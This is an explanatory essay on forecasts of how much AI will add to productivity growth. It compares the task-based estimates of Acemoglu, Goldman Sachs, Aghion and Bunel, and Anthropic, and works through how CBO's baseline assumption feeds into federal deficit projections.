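National statistics can't yet show how much AI adds to productivity, so most forecasters start from individual tasks. They estimate how much labour AI saves on the tasks it can do, then add up the savings across the economy. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Most use much the same formula but put different numbers into it. To forecast growth, they add their estimate to a baseline growth rate, so a forecaster who is right about AI can still be wrong about growth if the baseline is wrong.

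### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, which in his version means multiplying four numbers.

Acemoglu began with the share of work that AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues had asked the language model GPT-4 to rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI could handle. Acemoglu dropped every task rated at half or less and weighted the rest by the pay of the people who do them. The remaining tasks accounted for 20% of the US wage bill.

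Employers won't use AI where it costs more than the labour it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) can do. Acemoglu had no such estimate for other kinds of AI, so he applied 23% to all the exposed tasks, which left 4.6% of the economy's work.

For the saving on each task he averaged two experiments. People doing short writing tasks finished 40% faster with ChatGPT, and customer service agents worked 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so a 27% saving on labour cuts total costs by 14.4%. The whole calculation is

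$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

After ten years, TFP is 0.66% higher than it would have been without AI. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He classified about 27% of the exposed work as hard, meaning tasks such as diagnosing or advising, where success is difficult to define. Nobody had measured AI's savings on such work, so he guessed 7%, half the gain in the customer service experiment. This lowered his ten-year total to 0.53%.

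To allow for induced investment, Acemoglu assumed that the capital stock would grow enough to raise GDP by 1.75 times the TFP gain. This gives a GDP gain of 1.16% over ten years, or 0.93% when hard tasks are taken into account. He also tried two more generous inputs, each of which raises the TFP gain to 0.89%. One adds an experiment in which programmers finished 56% faster. The other lets the cost of AI fall by 10% a year, which makes about 30% of exposed tasks worth automating.

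### From 0.1 points a year to 1.5

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Acemoglu's comparable estimate is 1.16% over ten years, or about 0.12 points a year. His lower figure of 0.07 points a year is for total factor productivity.

Acemoglu multiplies labour cost savings by 0.535 to get total cost savings, and later multiplies by 1.75 to allow for investment. These two steps nearly cancel, so the rise in output per hour is roughly the share of work affected times the labour saved on it. A higher forecast therefore requires a larger value for at least one of these. The table starts from his inputs and changes one at a time.

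| Work exposed to AI | Share of it worth automating | Labour saved | Output per hour, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 100% | 27% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 100% | 64% | 1.5 |

The bottom row gives Goldman's number. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues put exposure at 25%, close to Acemoglu's figure, but did not reduce it for tasks that would cost too much to automate. This omission accounts for about a fourfold difference. The rest comes from a larger saving, which they estimated differently.

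They assumed that AI would replace 7% of workers, most of whom would find jobs that were only slightly less productive, and would help another 63% get more done. They based the size of that help on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where adoption raised growth in output per worker by between 1.7 and 6.8 percentage points a year. If AI replaces nobody, the estimate falls only to 1.2 points, so most of the gain comes from people who keep their jobs. Since 70% of workers have some exposure to AI, a gain of 1.2 points across all workers means that the exposed workers' productivity grows about 1.7 points a year faster for ten years.

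The evidence for such a long run of gains is thin. Early adopters may have been growing quickly anyway, and a jump in the first years after adoption needn't continue for a decade. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate. Their scenarios range from 0.3 points, if AI can do only simple tasks such as skimming an article for its main point, to 2.9 if it becomes much more capable. The boost halves if the gains take 20 years to arrive.

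The forecast's ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than on a fixed date, because the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began at about that level of adoption. In April 2026, 20% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey were using AI. By that measure the boom hasn't started, so slow growth now would not prove the forecast wrong.

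### A reply that keeps the formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, ten times his figure:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068 \text{ over ten years}$$

Their exposure figure is 3 times Acemoglu's, their share worth automating is 2.2 times his, and their labour saving is 1.5 times his. A small difference in labour's share of costs accounts for the rest of the gap.

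There is a good case for raising the share worth automating above 23%. That figure describes what would pay at the computing costs of the time, which had been falling by about 22% a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 50% within ten years if costs kept falling at that pace. Acemoglu objects that cheaper chips don't cut the cost of a task by the same proportion, since programming and data cost money too. His objection supports a figure below 50%, but it is a weak reason to keep 23% for a decade.

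The 60% for exposure is harder to defend. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they contain, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed tasks make up the same share of GDP. Two task-based studies they also cite give 18.5% and 19.9%. With exposure at 20% and their other inputs unchanged, AI adds 0.23 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points by using the lowest and highest values they considered reasonable for every input.

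Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework and adds a path for how adoption spreads. It projects that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, a little over twice Acemoglu's TFP gain.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from the effects of earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points a year faster in 1921–32 than in 1899–1913, which they treat as the effect of electricity. American growth was 0.8 points faster in 1996–2007 than in the years before, which they treat as the effect of computers. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth.

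This credits the technology with the entire acceleration. That matters little for computers, because growth accountants attribute a rise of 0.73 points to computing after 1995. The European comparison is much less reliable. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the war and the rebuilding, but recovery from a war can last well over a decade, as it seems to have done after 1945. For the United States, which had no rebuilding to do, estimates of electricity's contribution in the 1920s range from 0.14 points a year to about 1.

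### Anthropic's estimate and its revision

In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the experiments with 100,000 real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone and how long it took with AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by the time and pay that go into each task, counted no gain on tasks missing from the sample, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour and 1.1 to TFP growth.

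Those totals imply that the tasks in the sample make up only about 11% of paid work, so Anthropic's estimate is high because of the size of the saving and the way Anthropic counts it. If a ten-minute task takes two minutes, Acemoglu's method counts a gain of 80%. Anthropic takes the logarithm of the ratio, ln 5, and counts about 160%. This is correct if people keep spending the same amount of time on the task and do five times as much of it. If they instead do the same amount and spread the freed time over all their work, output per hour rises by about 10% over the decade, and Anthropic's estimate falls from 1.8 points to 0.9.

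The 80% saving is far above what controlled experiments have found. Anthropic lists trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI slowed people down. Conversations don't include the time people later spend checking or fixing the output, and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. With Acemoglu's 27% saving on the same 11% of work, the estimate would be about 0.35 percentage points a year.

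In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations, this time multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, which was around two thirds in the chatbot. That lowered the estimate to 1.2 points. For requests that companies' own software sends to Claude, the estimate was 1.0 points.

Anthropic then allowed for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. When Anthropic assumed that the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another, the estimate after allowing for failures fell to 0.8 for the chatbot and 0.6 for company software. When it assumed that people can easily shift towards whatever AI speeds up most, the estimate before allowing for failures rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

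The cutoff for including tasks, described in a footnote, matters more than any of these. Anthropic used only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. The larger sample therefore does not independently confirm that figure. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. A bigger sample contains more rare tasks, and the method applies a large saving from each one across the whole economy, so the total depends partly on how many conversations Anthropic examined.

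### Which inputs have gone out of date

Most of these inputs describe AI that firms have since replaced. The programmers in the experiment Acemoglu used as a check worked with a tool built on a version of GPT-3, and the writers used ChatGPT-3.5. The ratings of which tasks were exposed came from GPT-4. The firm studies behind Goldman's estimate date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

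Even Anthropic's data went out of date within weeks. The January estimate uses conversations from mid-November 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. On a software test run by the research group METR, the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours, and Opus 4.5 did so on tasks that take about five. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 by the time it published its next usage report, which covers February (Anthropic 2026). Success rates on a fixed set of tasks have very probably risen since the January estimate of 1.0 to 1.2, which would move that estimate back towards 1.8. Success rates in real conversations may not show this rise, because people give better models harder work.

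Better models would have a limited effect on Acemoglu's result unless they also widen the range of work that AI does. If AI did the 4.6% of tasks entirely without people and at no cost, the labour saving would be 100% instead of 27%, and TFP would be 2.5% higher after ten years, or 0.25 points a year. A larger gain requires AI to do a larger share of work, so the 23% borrowed from computer vision is the input that most needs replacing.

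Current usage offers a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. If the 41% of American workers who used generative AI in late 2025 did so for 11% of their hours, AI would already affect about 4.5% of all work, close to the share he expected after ten years. Surveys of how many hours people use AI, and how much time it saves them, would therefore narrow the range of forecasts more than another list of tasks AI could do in principle.

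### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers existing tasks that become cheaper. Acemoglu names several effects it leaves out, some of which could be larger than the one he measured.

Acemoglu warns that some of the new products and kinds of work AI might create could raise GDP while making people worse off. In a study he cites, college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram but would also pay $19 to have everyone they know stop. If AI created new activities of this sort worth 2% of GDP, measured output would rise by 2% and welfare would fall by about 0.7%. He calls this calculation speculative.

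AI could also speed up research. Acemoglu left this out because he doubted that large advances would come within ten years. Aghion and Bunel consider it the main reason their own estimate might be too low, since faster invention can raise the growth rate permanently, while cheaper production gives a one-time gain. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises American TFP by about 25%. On that estimate, making researchers 10% more productive would eventually raise TFP by about 3%, nearly five times Acemoglu's total, though this could take decades. Aghion and Bunel note that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but people still have to make and test them.

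The formula also assumes undistorted markets. If AI leads firms to expand where extra output is worth more than it costs, as railroads apparently did, the gain will exceed the cost saving. If it helps a few companies keep out competitors, the gain could be smaller than the cost saving. Aghion and Bunel think this happened with computers after about 2005, and they point out that large technology companies have dominated AI from the start.

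Assumptions about induced investment can raise or lower the estimate. In using a factor of 1.75, Acemoglu assumed that firms add all the extra capital within ten years, although capital usually takes longer to adjust. He also assumed that users of AI wouldn't need to invest much, and he left out what developers spend, so his estimate excludes any capital deepening from data centres. When he assumed that investment would respond as it did to earlier automation, the estimated GDP gain rose to between 1.4% and 1.56%. The extra capital raises welfare by less than it raises GDP, because people give up some consumption to pay for it.

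Acemoglu also ignored the cost of reorganising work, and including it would lower his estimate. He cites research in which the flat part of the J-curve for digital technologies lasts at least 20 years.

### Adding AI to past growth

A forecaster who adds AI's effect to average past growth assumes that the earlier technologies behind that growth will keep contributing as much as before.

Output per hour in the US grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth accountants credit computing with about 0.6 points a year for 2004 to 2012. If that rate held from 2007 to 2019, everything else contributed 0.9 points a year. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to contribute 0.5 points a year.

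| Points of growth a year | Other sources | Older computing | AI | Total | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes on top | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 22% |
| AI replaces half of older computing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 18% |
| AI replaces all of it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 15% |

AI contributes the same amount in every row, but growth in the bottom row is still slower than the pre-AI rate, which would have raised output per hour by 16% in ten years.

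AI will probably replace some of the growth that other technology would have produced, because the two compete for the same budgets and engineers. Goldman Sachs made a large allowance for this. Its economists still estimated that AI could raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, but forecast that it would add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. They explained that their forecasts already included technological progress, that investment in information and communication technology had been the main source of productivity growth for 20 to 30 years, and that underlying growth was slowing. They also expected adoption to take time, so double counting doesn't explain the whole reduction.

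The table's middle row is consistent with two different effects of AI. If firms buy AI in place of software that would have kept raising their productivity, growth without AI would have been 1.5%, and AI's net effect is 0.2 points. If the older software's productivity gains were running out anyway, growth without AI would have been 1.2%, and AI's effect is the full 0.5 points. The growth forecast is 1.7% in both cases, so a forecaster could get growth exactly right and still misjudge AI's effect by more than half.

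*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a baseline of the second kind and adds AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy. Without AI, growth in GDP per head declines to 1.8% a year by 2100. With AI about as important as earlier information technology, growth settles at 2.1% from the middle of the century. AI adds 0.3 percentage points by 2100 by preventing a slowdown, with no boom at any stage. A forecaster who took 2.1% as the trend and added 0.3 points for AI would get 2.4% instead of 2.1%.

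Research on past automation supports treating AI as part of the existing growth trend. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation produced around half of past growth. If they are right and AI continues automation at the same pace, extending the past growth rate already accounts for AI. AI raises growth above the trend only if it automates work faster than earlier machines did, or if the machines it introduces improve faster.

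### The Congressional Budget Office's 0.1 points

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares Congress's budget projections, included an AI effect in its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS. It assumed that generative AI would raise total factor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), from the Canadian bank BMO, reports that this raises output by 1% by 2036, and that most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to growth in output per hour. BMO itself expects a gain closer to 0.1 points than to 1.0.

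The assumption has little visible effect on the headline forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO (2026) lists AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, but expects lower immigration and the fading effect of the 2025 tax and spending law to offset those forces.

Small differences in growth still matter for the budget because they accumulate. CSIS, citing CBO's sensitivity analysis, says that each 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by roughly $300 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If growth is 0.1 points slower, GDP is 0.1% lower in the first year and 1% lower in the tenth, an average of about 0.55%. If GDP averages $39 trillion, that is about $215 billion a year, and if taxes take 17% of it, the government loses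 about $365 billion over the decade. Penn Wharton Budget Model preliminarily estimates that its larger AI effect would cut deficits by $400 billion.

If AI only replaces gains that older technology would have brought, the right adjustment to the baseline is zero, and CBO's projected deficits are about $300 billion too low. That is a little over 1% of the $24.4 trillion it projects for 2027 to 2036. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimates that four other economic scenarios, each less favourable than CBO's forecast, would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the total.

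CSIS gives much larger figures for a different error, assuming that the gains firms made by shedding hoarded labour will last. Luck estimates that the government will borrow $1.1 trillion more than projected if half of those gains reverse as hiring returns to normal, and $2.2 trillion more if all of them do. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth, the larger figure would mean that over ten years productivity grows about 0.7 points a year more slowly than CBO expects.

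The error would be that large only if CBO expected most of the recent pickup to last, and its growth forecast suggests it doesn't. If total hours worked rise by 0.3% a year, the forecast GDP growth of 1.8% implies that output per hour will grow by about 1.5%, close to the rate from 2007 to 2019 and well below the 2.3% or so of recent years. On that assumption, CBO already expects most of the pickup to fade, so Luck's $2.2 trillion overstates what its fading would cost. The $300 billion that depends on AI itself would still be at risk.
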